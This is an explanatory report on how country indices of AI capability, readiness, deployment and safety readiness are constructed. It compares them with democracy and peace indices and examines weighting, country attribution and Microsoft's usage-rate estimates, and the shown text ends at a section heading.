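# Country Indices of AI Capability, Deployment and Safety Readiness: How They Are Built, How They Mislead and How to Make Them Trustworthy

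## What country indices of AI are, and the older indices they resemble

A country index of artificial intelligence (AI) is a published set of scores that compares countries on some aspect of AI, such as the number of advanced models their companies build or the safeguards in their laws. Most are composite indices, which give each country a single score that combines several indicators. An indicator is one measured quantity or coded fact, such as a year's private investment in AI or whether a country has an AI law.

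Country indices were in use long before they were applied to AI. Since 1990 the United Nations has published the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income in one number. In 2001 it added a Technology Achievement Index, with eight indicators that include patents, internet access and years of schooling. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's research centre used this second index as the teaching example in their *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which is still a standard manual. The Handbook cites a 2006 count of more than 160 composite indices in circulation. Puerta Pereira, in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, traces the idea of an AI index to a 2017 proposal by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, which led to Stanford University's AI Index in the same year.

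New indices keep appearing. In July 2026 a Chinese state institute scored 46 countries on 41 indicators, placing the United States first with 78.44 points and China second with 60.49 (刘, 2026, *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*). In September WITSA (2026), an alliance of technology industry associations, launched a "Global AI Index", which shares its name with an older, separate index from the news company Tortoise Media. In November the Swiss business school IMD published its *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026* (2026).

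### How a composite index is made

The OECD lists ten steps for building an index, some of which are statistical checks on the others. The working sequence is to define a concept, choose indicators, collect and normalise data, set weights, aggregate and publish.

The concept is what a score should reflect, and the indicators stand in for it. The Handbook's motto for this step is "What is badly defined is likely to be badly measured", and the OECD advises makers to decide what they want to measure before looking at which figures exist. In new policy fields, where there is little theory, the choice can be very subjective.

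Next, the makers pick indicators, and they often mix inputs with outputs. An innovation index may add research spending to the number of new products. The OECD argues that a measure of innovation performance should include only the products, or products per unit of spending. The same mistake is possible in an AI index, where investment is an input and a working model is an output. Country size also affects scores, because raw counts favour large countries and figures per head can favour small ones.

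The makers of an index must next deal with missing data. They can drop a country with missing figures or estimate the figures from other information, which is called imputation. Most imputation methods assume that whether a figure is missing has nothing to do with its value, and no statistical test can detect when that assumption is false. It fails when rich households decline to report their income, and it would fail if a government kept quiet about its AI systems because it had many of them.

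Normalisation converts the indicators to a common scale, since nobody can add dollars to percentages. A common method, called min-max, places each country between the lowest and the highest value observed:

normalised value = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The makers then give each indicator a weight, meaning its share of the total, and aggregate the indicators. The simplest way is to multiply each normalised value by its weight and add the results.

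An invented example shows how much these last steps can affect a ranking. Country A attracts $200 of AI investment per person, and 20% of its people use AI. Country B attracts $50 per person, and 60% of its people use AI. Country C attracts no investment, and 10% of its people use AI. After min-max normalisation, A scores 1.0 for investment and 0.2 for use, B scores 0.25 and 1.0, and C scores zero on both. With equal weights, B beats A by 0.625 to 0.60. If the makers put 60% of the weight on investment, A wins by 0.68 to 0.55, though neither country has changed. The example also shows compensation, which means that a high score on one indicator can make up for a low score on another, as A's investment does for its low use of AI.

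Publishers turn the scores into ranks, tiers and maps, and the ranks can change even after publication. In December 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported that China stood sixth in a new ranking by the British consultancy Oxford Insights. In January 2026 the consultancy replaced its report with a new version (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026), which ranks China eighth.

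People have long disagreed about whether to combine many indicators into one score, and the OECD describes the debate without trying to settle it. Supporters argue that a single score captures something real and attracts the attention of the press, and therefore of policymakers. Opponents would stop at a good set of indicators because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary. Stanford takes a middle course by publishing a default ranking and letting users change the weights.

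### What the current AI indices set out to measure

Puerta Pereira compared nine AI indices and sorted them into those about development and adoption, those about governance and responsibility, and a few that span both. The division is sound but coarse, because its development group puts countries that build AI together with countries that only have the conditions to use it. Four narrower concepts better distinguish what the indices measure. AI capability is the ability of actors in a country to build or run AI, including their models, computing power and skilled staff. AI readiness covers conditions thought to help a country adopt AI or cope with it, whether or not it has done so. AI deployment is actual use by people, firms or the state. Safety readiness is a state's ability to find, prevent and respond to harm from AI systems.

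A country can rank much higher on AI capability than on deployment. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the United States produces more top-tier models than any other country but ranks 24th in the share of its population that uses generative AI, at 28.3%, compared with 61% in Singapore.

Two indices, Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool and Tortoise's Global AI Index, deal mainly with capability. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines AI vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies within a country. The 2024 version used 42 indicators, from patents, notable models and supercomputers to the tone of social media posts about AI. The current edition, described in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues,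 2025), uses fewer indicators and extends the data through 2024. Tortoise's index ranks countries on investment, innovation and implementation, so it also covers deployment. It had 122 indicators in 2024, many of them not specific to AI, as Puerta Pereira notes. Its sixth edition ranks the United States first, China second and Singapore third, according to *Global AI Index 2025*, a summary by the software company Comland.

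Two other indices concern readiness. Oxford Insights used to assess how ready a government was to use AI in public services. For the 2025 edition, Iida and colleagues instead used 69 indicators to measure how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, but the index still has "readiness" in its name. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) takes the simple average of four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and legal frameworks. Its indicators include fixed telephone lines per hundred people and the reliability of the postal service. Those may be fair signs of whether an economy can absorb a new technology, but they don't measure anything specific to AI.

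The AI Global Surveillance Index covers deployment by the state. Steven Feldstein built it in 2019 at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and updated it in 2022. It draws on public reports to record which governments use AI for surveillance and which kinds they use. It is an index in a looser sense, because it codes these uses by country but doesn't combine them into a weighted total.

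The other indices concern governance. For the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI), researchers around the world gather evidence on laws, government initiatives and civil society. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, organise its 38 indicators around human rights and subtract a penalty where a government uses AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk. The second edition compares 135 countries, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, a press release from the index's producer, the Global Center on AI Governance. The AGILE Index, from a group of Chinese research institutes, uses 43 indicators that draw on policy documents, research output and exposure to risk. The OECD uses the 28 indicators of its OECD.AI Index, all specific to AI, to assess how its members carry out its own Recommendation on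 AI.

| Main concept | Index | Producer | Latest edition | Countries | Main type of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford HAI | 2025; update due by end of 2026 | 36 | Public counts, expert weights |
| Capability, some deployment | Global AI Index | Tortoise Media | 2025 | 83 (2024 edition) | Counts, many not specific to AI |
| Readiness | Government AI Readiness Index | Oxford Insights | 2025, revised January 2026 | 195 | Statistics and policy evidence |
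| Readiness | AI Preparedness Index | IMF | 2023 | 174 | Official statistics, opinion surveys |
| Deployment for surveillance | AI Global Surveillance Index | Carnegie Endowment | 2022 | 179 | Coded public reports |
| Governance | Global Index on Responsible AI | Global Center on AI Governance | 2026 | 135 | Researchers' survey, statistics |
| Governance | AGILE Index | Chinese research institutes | 2025 | 40 | Policy documents, counts |
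| Governance | OECD.AI Index | OECD | 2026 | OECD members | AI-specific indicators |

No index in the table is devoted to safety readiness. Trust and Safety is one of GIRAI's five dimensions, and Resilience, which includes preparation for new risks to national security, is one of Oxford Insights' six pillars. A minister who wants to know which states could handle a serious AI accident must use sub-scores that the makers designed for something broader. The indices also measure different concepts, which helps explain why China can be second in one ranking and eighth in another.

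### The democracy and peace indices

Political scientists have been scoring countries on disputed concepts since the 1970s, and five of their indices recur in the sections that follow.

Freedom House, an American non-profit, has published *Freedom in the World* every year since 1973. Its analysts answer 25 questions about each country, ten on political rights and fifteen on civil liberties, and give each answer zero to four points, for a maximum of 100. Outside advisers review the draft scores. The total determines whether a country is rated free, partly free or not free. For much of its history the organisation published only coarse ratings, and outsiders could not see how it had arrived at them.

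The American political scientist Ted Robert Gurr started Polity, also in the 1970s. Its coders look at how a country chooses its chief executive, what limits that person's power and how open political competition is. They subtract an autocracy score from a democracy score, which gives a scale from −10 to +10. The data go back to 1800 and cover states with more than half a million people. Polity leaves out civil liberties, so it is narrower than Freedom House's index, although researchers have often used the two as substitutes.

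V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, is the youngest and most elaborate of the democracy projects. Several thousand experts answer detailed questions about countries they know, and the project aims for at least five experts on each question that calls for judgement. A statistical model estimates how strict and how consistent each expert is, and V-Dem publishes its scores with a margin of uncertainty. It publishes separate indices for electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian democracy rather than choosing a single definition.

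The Economist Intelligence Unit launched its Democracy Index in 2006. The index covers 167 countries and territories with 60 questions in five categories. It averages the category scores into an overall score from zero to ten and sorts countries into four types of regime, from full democracy to authoritarian. The answers come from the firm's analysts, whom it does not name, and from opinion polls where polls exist.

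Of the five, the Global Peace Index is built most like an AI index. It covers 163 countries and has been produced since 2007 by the Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank based in Sydney. Its 23 indicators mix counts, such as homicides and deaths in conflict, with analysts' ratings of things like political terror. A panel of experts sets the weights. As with AI indices, people also disagree about how to interpret what it measures. It includes military spending and arms exports, which some people see as threats to peace and others as its guarantee.

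### Validity, reliability and how far the comparison holds

Debates about these indices concern two properties, validity and reliability. Validity is how well a score reflects the concept it is said to measure. Reliability is how consistently repeating the measurement gives the same score.

Suppose the makers of an index judge safety readiness by whether a government has published a national AI strategy. Ten coders working separately will nearly always agree, and they will give the same answers a month later, so the measure is almost perfectly reliable. But it is hardly valid, because a government can pass with a strategy about attracting investors and have nobody on its staff who could investigate a faulty AI system in a hospital. Now suppose the makers ask ten specialists how well the state would cope with such a failure. That question is much closer to safety readiness, but the specialists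 will disagree more. Asking more specialists would help to average out their differences, whereas adding a hundred coders would not make the strategy question any more valid. Many AI indices rely on things that are easy to count, and the coders' agreement about them can be mistaken for accuracy.

The older indices are a fair guide partly because democracy and peace, like AI readiness, cannot be measured directly, so somebody has to choose proxies. Both kinds of index also have the least evidence where it matters most. Coders who score closed dictatorships have always had little to work with, and Iida and colleagues report the same trouble with China, whose position in their ranking they think is too low. They cite limited openness about government projects, restricted access to deployment data and a domestic industry that runs largely apart from Western platforms. The scores and ranks also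 matter politically. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, uses Freedom House scores when it selects countries for grants. AI ranks do not yet decide much funding, but governments care about them. *+14 spots in a year* (2025), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, presents the country's climb to 40th place as a step toward global leadership in technology.

Most political institutions change slowly enough to be scored once a year, though a yearly democracy score can miss a coup in December. AI changes too fast for annual scoring, which weakens the comparison with older indices. Stanford HAI reports that scores on a leading test of programming skill rose from 60% of the human baseline to nearly 100% within a year, and that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025. The data in Stanford's ranking of countries stop at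 the end of 2024, before any of those changes in the lead.

The comparison with democracy indices is weaker still because democracy is a property of a state, whereas companies made more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025 and disclose least about the most capable systems. A company can also have its head office in one country and its data centres in another, and it almost certainly depends on chips from a single Taiwanese manufacturer. Freedom House and Polity never had to decide which country a political institution belonged to, so they offer no rule for dividing credit for an AI model between countries.

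## Deciding what the index measures

Before the makers of an index can divide credit for an AI model between countries, they have to decide what to measure. Political scientists have argued for decades about this step in scoring democracies. *Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy* (2002), by Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen, is central to that debate. They divided the making of an index into choosing a definition, measuring its parts and combining the results, and concluded that no democracy index then in use did all three well.

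### Definitions that are too wide, too thin or badly arranged

Munck and Verkuilen checked each definition for four faults, which Møller and Skaaning (2021), in *Varieties of Measurement*, later looked for in newer indices.

A definition is too broad if it includes attributes that belong to another concept. Freedom House's checklist once covered freedom from war and from gross economic inequality, which Munck and Verkuilen thought did not belong in a measure of democracy. A researcher who wants to know whether democracies fight fewer wars cannot use a score that already counts peace as part of democracy.

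A definition is too thin if it leaves out something essential. The Polity democracy index, for example, does not record who may vote, so its coders gave Switzerland the top score from 1848 onwards, although Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971.

The other two faults concern how the attributes are organized. Redundancy means two attributes measure the same thing, so one fact counts twice in a country's score. Munck and Verkuilen found this in Polity, whose coders rate both how far a state regulates political participation and how competitive that participation is. Conflation means attributes are grouped under a heading where they do not belong. Munck and Verkuilen objected that Freedom House grouped largely unrelated questions under each of its two headings, political rights and civil liberties.

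Marshall, Gurr and colleagues (2002), who produce Polity, replied in the same journal. *Polity IV, 1800-1999* objects that the critique left out the categories beneath Polity's ratings, which made the coding look as if it had no logic, and it supplies those categories. This is a fair defence of the coding, but it does not help with the missing voters, since categories for how a country picks its leader do not show how many adults have a say.

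Møller and Skaaning found the same faults in newer work. The Economist Intelligence Unit counts participation and a democratic political culture as parts of democracy, arguing that democracy begins to wither when citizens stop taking part. Møller and Skaaning reply that this describes a possible cause of democracy rather than a component of it. They similarly object that the Bertelsmann Transformation Index, a German rating of countries outside the established Western democracies, mixes how democratic a country is with how stable its democracy is. A data set by Boix, Miller and Rosato has the opposite problem. It is based on the political scientist Robert Dahl's concept of democracy, which requires freedom of speech and association, but it leaves those freedoms out.

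Scoring each attribute separately avoids some of this trouble. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, explains in The Loop's *How to measure democracy* that it defines democracy broadly but publishes a value for each core attribute and no single value for democracy. Readers who think one of the attributes doesn't belong can ignore it.

### From a broad idea to a score

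*Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) describes four levels in going from an idea to a number. The table below shows each level for Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, including the scores that Fattorini and colleagues calculated from 2023 data.

| Level | What it is | Stanford's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All the meanings that people attach to a word | Being strong in AI |
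| Systematised concept | The definition that one group of researchers adopts | Activity, development and impact of AI in a country |
| Indicators | What the researchers count or code | 42 indicators, such as patents, private investment and supercomputers |
| Scores | The result for each country | United States 70.06, China 40.17, United Kingdom 27.21 |

Adcock and Collier's main advice is to separate arguments about which definition to adopt from arguments about whether the scores fit it. Stanford's education indicators show why. A critic who thinks education has no place in AI vibrancy is objecting to the concept, and no data could settle that. Another critic may accept education but object that Fattorini and colleagues count only AI study programmes taught in English, and that the United Kingdom leads the education category. This objection is to the measurement, and better data on courses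 in other languages would meet it.

Stanford's index has a larger gap between its definition and its indicators. The definition includes impact, but almost none of the indicators measure what AI has changed in a country. Job postings and hiring come closest. Fattorini and colleagues considered adding the share of businesses that use AI but left it out because the surveys covered too few countries. That was reasonable, but they kept "impact" in the definition, so readers will assume that the score reflects it.

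Adcock and Collier warn against two opposite errors in choosing a definition. One is to assume that any definition will do, but readers already associate a word with a limited range of meanings, and they will misunderstand or dismiss a score that falls outside it. The other is to insist that a definition is what the word really means instead of explaining why it suits the researchers' purpose. A definition rarely fits in one sentence, because the index's makers have to spell out the parts of the concept and how they relate. Even then, Adcock and Collier add, the claim that a score captures the concept remains a hypothesis that needs evidence.

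### What counts as peace

The Institute for Economics and Peace defines peace as the absence of violence or fear of violence, which the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung called negative peace. Its Global Peace Index has three groups of indicators: conflict, including deaths in wars at home and abroad; safety within a country, including homicides, terrorism and fear of crime; and militarisation, including military spending as a share of the economy, soldiers per head and the trade in heavy weapons.

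The institute defined peace narrowly, as the absence of violence, because the concept is hard to define and this is its simplest and most measurable meaning. It puts the attitudes and institutions that sustain peace in a separate Positive Peace Index. This separates causes from their effect, as Møller and Skaaning wanted the democracy indices to do.

In 2007, soon after the index's first edition came out, the American writer Riane Eisler argued in the *Christian Science Monitor* that it was very inaccurate because it ignored violence against women and children. The index's homicide figures do include people killed by their partners or parents, but most abuse in the home is not fatal, and it is plainly violence under the institute's own definition. The institute could therefore accept Eisler's objection by changing its indicators and keeping its concept. But many countries have no regular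 survey of domestic violence, and police figures rise when victims start to trust the police, so an indicator based on them could penalise the countries that deal with the problem best. An index maker without better data can at least state the omission next to the ranking.

The objection to counting military spending is conceptual, since tanks in a depot are not violence. The institute includes spending because it sees a link between a country's build-up of arms and how peaceful the country is at home and abroad, but that causal claim is disputed. *The Economist*, whose sister company compiled the first edition, expected complaints that the index would please freeloaders, countries that are peaceful because others pay to defend them. Iceland, which has no standing army and belongs to NATO, has come first every year since 2008. A country that rearms after an invasion, meanwhile, loses points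 for the spending as well as the deaths. The institute has a case for tracking militarisation, which may well predict future wars, but a much weaker one for adding it to a measure of present violence. A separate score would let the institute track militarisation without changing what the index measures.

### The same faults in AI indices

Fattorini and colleagues give a reason for each of the eight groups of indicators in Stanford's tool, and many of the reasons are causal: education prepares a workforce, public opinion influences adoption, and research depends on infrastructure. These inputs may well help AI to develop, but the tool adds them to the models, patents and companies that are supposed to result.

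Some of Stanford's indicators overlap. A single open model can add to its country's counts of notable models, foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) and open-access foundation models. Two more indicators, the number of supercomputers and their combined computing power, come from the same public list. Unless the weights allow for this, a country gets credit several times for one achievement. Stanford also counts AI-related laws as a sign of vibrancy, so a law that bans some use of AI raises the score as much as one that funds research.

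The most serious conflation in this field is treating capability, readiness, deployment and safety readiness as degrees of one thing called AI leadership. Countries often do better on one of these than on another. Denmark has high readiness, ranking near the top of the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, but modest capability, since no Danish company has built a leading model. The United States ranks 24th for the use of generative AI, so its deployment lags behind its capability.

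Safety readiness has no index score to compare, but the United Kingdom's example suggests that it can be ahead of capability. In 2023 the British government founded the first national AI safety institute, which tests advanced models made mostly by American companies. The country's vibrancy score that year was well under half the American one. Safety readiness can also lag behind deployment. A government can buy facial recognition cameras for every large station without employing anyone who can measure how often they misidentify people.

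An average across these concepts would be misleading. Suppose one country scores 90 for capability and 10 for safety readiness, and another scores 10 and 90. Both average 50, though the first has powerful systems with few safeguards, while the second has capable inspectors but few powerful systems for them to inspect. An official who wanted to reduce the risk of accidents would treat the two countries in opposite ways.

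Each of these concepts can be defined in more than one way. Safety readiness could mean a state's ability to handle harm in general or its ability relative to the amount of AI in use there. A small team of investigators may be enough where few hospitals use AI but far too small where all of them do. An index maker has to say which meaning applies before data collection starts, because only the second requires deployment figures.

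### Totals and amounts per head

Index makers must also decide whether to compare countries by totals or by amounts per head. The choice can reverse a ranking. Stanford's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. China's total is about twice the United Kingdom's, but its investment per head is much lower, with rough figures of $7 for China, $65 for the United Kingdom and $320 for the United States.

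Country totals and per-head figures are useful for different questions, although people sometimes present the per-head figure as the fairer one. Totals are the better guide to whether anyone in a country can train a very large model, because a single training run needs a great deal of coordinated computing power. A small, rich country may have more chips per person than China and still not have enough for one such run. Per-head figures are more useful for judging how far ordinary people and firms benefit from AI, or how much of a population lives under automated surveillance.

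Measuring safety readiness requires both total staff numbers and numbers adjusted for a country's size. Testing an advanced model for dangerous abilities takes about as many specialists in Estonia as in Germany, so an index should count testers without adjusting for population. The work of inspecting AI in schools and clinics grows with the number of sites, so the count of inspectors should be adjusted for size. Dividing all staff by population makes a tiny testing team in a small country look better than it is.

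Fattorini and colleagues use totals for Stanford's headline ranking and let users switch to amounts per person, which raises the rank of small countries such as Singapore. However, several indicators in the headline ranking are already rates, including the share of job postings that mention AI, the concentration of AI talent and internet speed. Others are yes-or-no facts that it makes no sense to divide by population, such as whether a country has a national AI strategy. The score therefore combines the amount of AI activity in a country with its intensity, and a reader cannot tell from a rise in rank which has grown.

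### Whose capability it is

Both totals and amounts per head depend on how the index maker assigns models, companies and data centres to countries. Suppose an American-owned company trains a model in a Norwegian data centre, and most of the researchers work in Paris. The index maker could credit the model to the United States, Norway or France.

Suppose an American-owned company trains a model on computers in Norway, and its researchers work in France. If credit for the model follows ownership, it goes to the United States. That rule suits questions about control, since the American government can regulate the company and limit what it exports. If credit follows the location of the computers, it goes to Norway, whose government can inspect the building or cut off its power. But the company can copy the finished model to another country within hours, and Norwegians may never have any say in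 how anyone uses it. If credit follows the researchers' workplace, it goes to France, which has the people who know how to build the next model, though they could move. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, raises the same problem because it has its head office in London and an American owner.

An index can also credit all three countries. Full counting gives each country one model, so the world total is three when only one model exists. Fractional counting gives each a third, which keeps the total right but assumes that ownership, computers and researchers contribute equally. Switching between these methods can change a country's count even when nothing its people do has changed.

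The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, has the most detailed published rules for such cases. It is a database of government-backed projects outside the United States and China, and its rules differ by type of asset. Computing infrastructure counts for a country only if the machines are physically there, or in the region if the programme is regional. A model or data set can count wherever its computers are, provided that public money goes directly to it and the government explicitly aims to build national capacity. A programme shared by several countries gets one regional entry, and a country that hosts a specific facility for it, as Finland does with the LUMI supercomputer, also gets a national entry.

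The researchers also record the role and country of incorporation of every outside partner a project depends on. These partners include chip makers, cloud companies and the developers of any existing model that the project adapts, even if they have no formal agreement with the government. Readers can therefore see when a "national" language model is an adapted foreign one running on American chips. CNAS admits that regional projects still require judgement. The database also cannot measure overall capability, because it tracks only projects with government backing, and a country with a thriving private industry and a passive government would hardly appear in it.

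A country's AI capability depends mainly on the researchers who work there and the computers they can use, while ownership is a better guide to who controls the resulting models. Capability indices would improve if they published the owner's country, the place of training and the researchers' workplace in separate columns and chose one of them for the headline score. Readers with a different question could then recalculate the ranking.

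### The Davos exchange of January 2026

Two of these problems, the mixing of concepts and the effect of country size, came up together in a public argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, had put India in a second group of AI powers. NDTV's *India In First Group Of AI Powers* quotes Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, as replying that "Stanford places India at 3rd in the world for AI preparedness." He said he did not know the IMF's criteria. According to Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung* (2026), he also claimed third place for AI penetration and AI talent.

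India came third, behind the United States and China, in the 2025 edition of Stanford's ranking, which measures AI vibrancy. Its position is very different in the IMF's AI Preparedness Index.

| | Stanford's vibrancy ranking | IMF's AI Preparedness Index |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | AI activity, development and impact | Conditions for adopting AI |
| Typical contents | Models, patents, investment, skills | Digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation, legal frameworks |
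| Effect of size | Totals favour large countries | Mostly rates and ratings, so size helps little |
| Countries | 36 | 174 |
| India's rank | 3rd | 80th |

The two ranks are compatible. India has an enormous number of software engineers and a fast-growing AI industry, which raise its totals. It also has hundreds of millions of people with little schooling or a poor internet connection, who lower its averages. And Stanford ranks only 36 countries, so India could not rank lower than 36th on its list.

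"Preparedness" is therefore the wrong word for Stanford's ranking, although the minister had some basis for using it. Some of the indicators do concern conditions, such as internet speed, study programmes and the existence of a national strategy. But Fattorini and colleagues distinguish their tool from the IMF's index, which they describe as covering readiness for AI adoption. "Penetration" can also mislead. Stanford's indicator of that name is based on the AI skills that workers list in their LinkedIn profiles, so it does not show what share of Indians use AI.

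Georgieva's basis for grouping countries is also unclear. NDTV's headline refers to an "IMF ranking", but neither news report gives her criteria. She probably didn't use the Preparedness Index, since a country ranked 80th would be unlikely to qualify for a second group of AI powers. She was more likely talking about capability. If so, Stanford's ranking was a relevant reply, and the minister merely gave it the wrong name.

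India's government had made the same substitution before, when it answered a question about the conditions for adopting AI across the country with figures on the output of its developers. In November 2024, two members of parliament asked whether India ranked 80th of 174 countries in an AI preparedness index whose four dimensions match those of the IMF's index. The written answer, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *AI Preparedness Index* (2024), neither confirms nor disputes the rank. The ministry instead cited Stanford's ranking, which then placed India among the top four countries for vibrancy, and India's 24.19% share of projects on the software platform GitHub.

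At Davos, Vaishnaw also argued, without relying on a ranking, that the returns from AI come from businesses using it. He said that models of 20 to 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) can handle about 95% of uses, and that India would probably become the world's largest supplier of AI services. This is a case for judging countries by deployment rather than by the size of their models. Usage figures could support or undermine it, but India's ranks of third for vibrancy and 80th for preparedness can't.

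## Measuring capability and adoption with counts and usage data

Index makers often prefer figures that need no judgement from coders, such as investment totals or numbers of users. The Finnish political scientist Tatu Vanhanen measured democracy in this way. His index takes two numbers from a country's latest national election. Competition is the percentage of votes that went to all parties except the largest, and participation is the percentage of the whole population that voted. Vanhanen multiplied them:

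index of democracy = competition × participation ÷ 100

Two people who start from the same election results will always get the same score, so the index is almost perfectly reliable, but its validity is weaker. Suppose half the population votes in each of two countries, and the largest party wins 52% of the vote in one and 35% in the other. The first country scores 24 and the second 32.5, though the gap may only reflect an electoral system that favours two big parties. In Niger, where more than half of the people are under 18, participation could not reach 50% even if every adult voted. The formula also leaves out whether the police harassed opposition candidates.

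Vanhanen defended simple figures with some faults as better than complicated ones that depend on a researcher's judgement. That is reasonable as long as users know the faults and can allow for them. Users of AI indicators often can't, because private firms collect much of the data for other purposes and publish little about what it leaves out.

### Counting models, money and people

Most of the 42 indicators that Fattorini and colleagues used for Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool come from outside collectors. The table lists the collectors for the six most common kinds of capability indicator.

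| Indicator | Collector | Usual basis for assigning a country |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models | Epoch AI, a research institute | Developers' institutions |
| Computing power | Top500, a twice-yearly list of supercomputers | Location of the machine |
| Private investment | Quid, a data company | Headquarters of the company that receives the money |
| Publications | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | Authors' institutions |
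| Patents | CSET | Patent office, or address of the inventor or owner |
| Skilled staff | LinkedIn | Location on a member's profile |

Epoch AI counts a model as notable if, for example, it advanced the state of the art or attracted many citations or users. Applying those criteria takes judgement, so even this count depends partly on who applies them. It misses models that companies keep for their own use, and it is more likely to miss models that get little coverage in English. It also gives every model equal weight, however capable the model is. The count therefore understates the capability of a country whose companies build a few very capable models and keep some of them private.

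The Top500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of equations at high numerical precision. AI training mostly uses lower precision, which suits different chips. The list also depends on owners submitting their machines voluntarily. Chinese owners have submitted few new machines in recent years, and cloud companies rarely submit the data centres where they train AI models, so the list understates the computing capacity of both leading countries, the United States and China.

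Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) includes a count of public and public-private AI supercomputers. By 2025, China had 85 and North America had 41. But this count excludes privately owned machines, and private companies own most of America's AI computing power. Epoch AI includes private machines and adds up the computing power of all the machines it covers. It estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in Epoch AI's dataset and China had 15%. A reader who saw only one of these figures would name the wrong leader or not realize that the answer depends on which owners are included.

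Investment totals have similar gaps. For 2025, Stanford HAI reports $285.88 billion for the United States, $20.92 billion for Europe and $12.41 billion for China. These figures come from Quid, which tracks deals between investors and companies, so they omit what established technology firms spend from their own revenue. They also omit much of the money that Chinese governments put into AI, which makes China look further behind than it is. A few deals can also dominate a year's total. The $40 billion funding round that OpenAI announced in March 2025 was more than three times China's total for the year.

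Counts of publications and patents probably overstate China's standing in AI. Fattorini and colleagues found that China led the world in AI journal and conference papers in 2023. Company laboratories keep much of their best work secret, so counting papers favours countries where universities do more of the research. Patent counts also depend on local incentives. Chinese local governments subsidised patent filings for years, while an American company may keep a method secret instead of patenting it.

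LinkedIn's figures on skilled staff cover only its members. Russia has blocked the site since 2016, and LinkedIn closed its last app for mainland China in 2023, so a count of AI engineers based on its data would be too low for both countries. A rate, such as AI engineers per thousand members, could be too high or too low, because the remaining members may be unusually international and well qualified. Other reports still reuse LinkedIn's figures. As Ata reports in *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption*, the World Bank's World Development Report 2026 cites the AI Index's LinkedIn data on the United Arab Emirates' net inflow of AI professionals, so the two reports' agreement on that point is not independent confirmation.

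### How one company's records become a national rate

Microsoft publishes a widely quoted ranking of economies by AI diffusion, its term for the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. The latest edition, released on 21 September 2026, covers 147 economies in the second quarter of the year. Worldwide use rose to 18.8%, with the United Arab Emirates first at 73.3% and Singapore second at 64.3%, according to the Thai news site RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026). 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) puts the United States 21st with 33.0%. The US share was up from 31.3% in the first quarter, but its rank was unchanged, which may explain the headline of MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

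Microsoft cannot observe most of the people counted in these percentages, so it estimates the rates. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) still refers readers to that paper.

The calculation starts with people who use Windows computers and let Microsoft collect diagnostic data. Misra and colleagues exclude anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month and calculate the percentage of the rest who visited an AI tool. One visit is enough to be counted, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

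In some countries, especially in parts of Europe, most users refuse to share their data. Where the sharing rate is below the world average, Misra and colleagues mix the country's figure with the global one:

adjusted rate = s × country's rate + (1 − s) × global rate

Here, s is the country's sharing rate divided by the world average. If people in a country share data half as often as average, half of its adjusted rate comes from the rest of the world.

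Next, they multiply by a factor for access to computers. They describe it as the percentage of the population with a desktop device, but it is really a relative scale. The country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1, and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1.0, as if everyone there had a computer. Finally they estimate use on phones from each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, add it to desktop use and subtract an estimate of the people who use both:

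national rate = desktop share + mobile share − (desktop share × mobile share)

An invented example shows how much these steps matter. In one country, 40% of the Windows users Microsoft can observe visited an AI tool. The country's sharing rate is half the average and the global rate is 20%, so the adjusted rate is 30%. Multiplying that by a device factor of 0.6 gives a desktop share of 18%. If mobile and desktop traffic are equal, the mobile share is also 18%, and the published rate would be 33%.

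Other assumptions give very different rates from the same records. Without the mixing step, the rate would be 42%. If people used AI on phones only half as much as their general browsing suggests, it would be 25%. The last formula also treats phone use and computer use as unrelated, though people who use ChatGPT on a computer are more likely to use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues accept this and expect a slight overestimate. At the extreme, if every phone user were also a desktop user, the rate would be 18%.

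The mixing step pulls a country's estimate toward the world average. Many European countries are well above that average, so the step probably understates use in those where few people share data.

### Phones, blocked services and Chinese products

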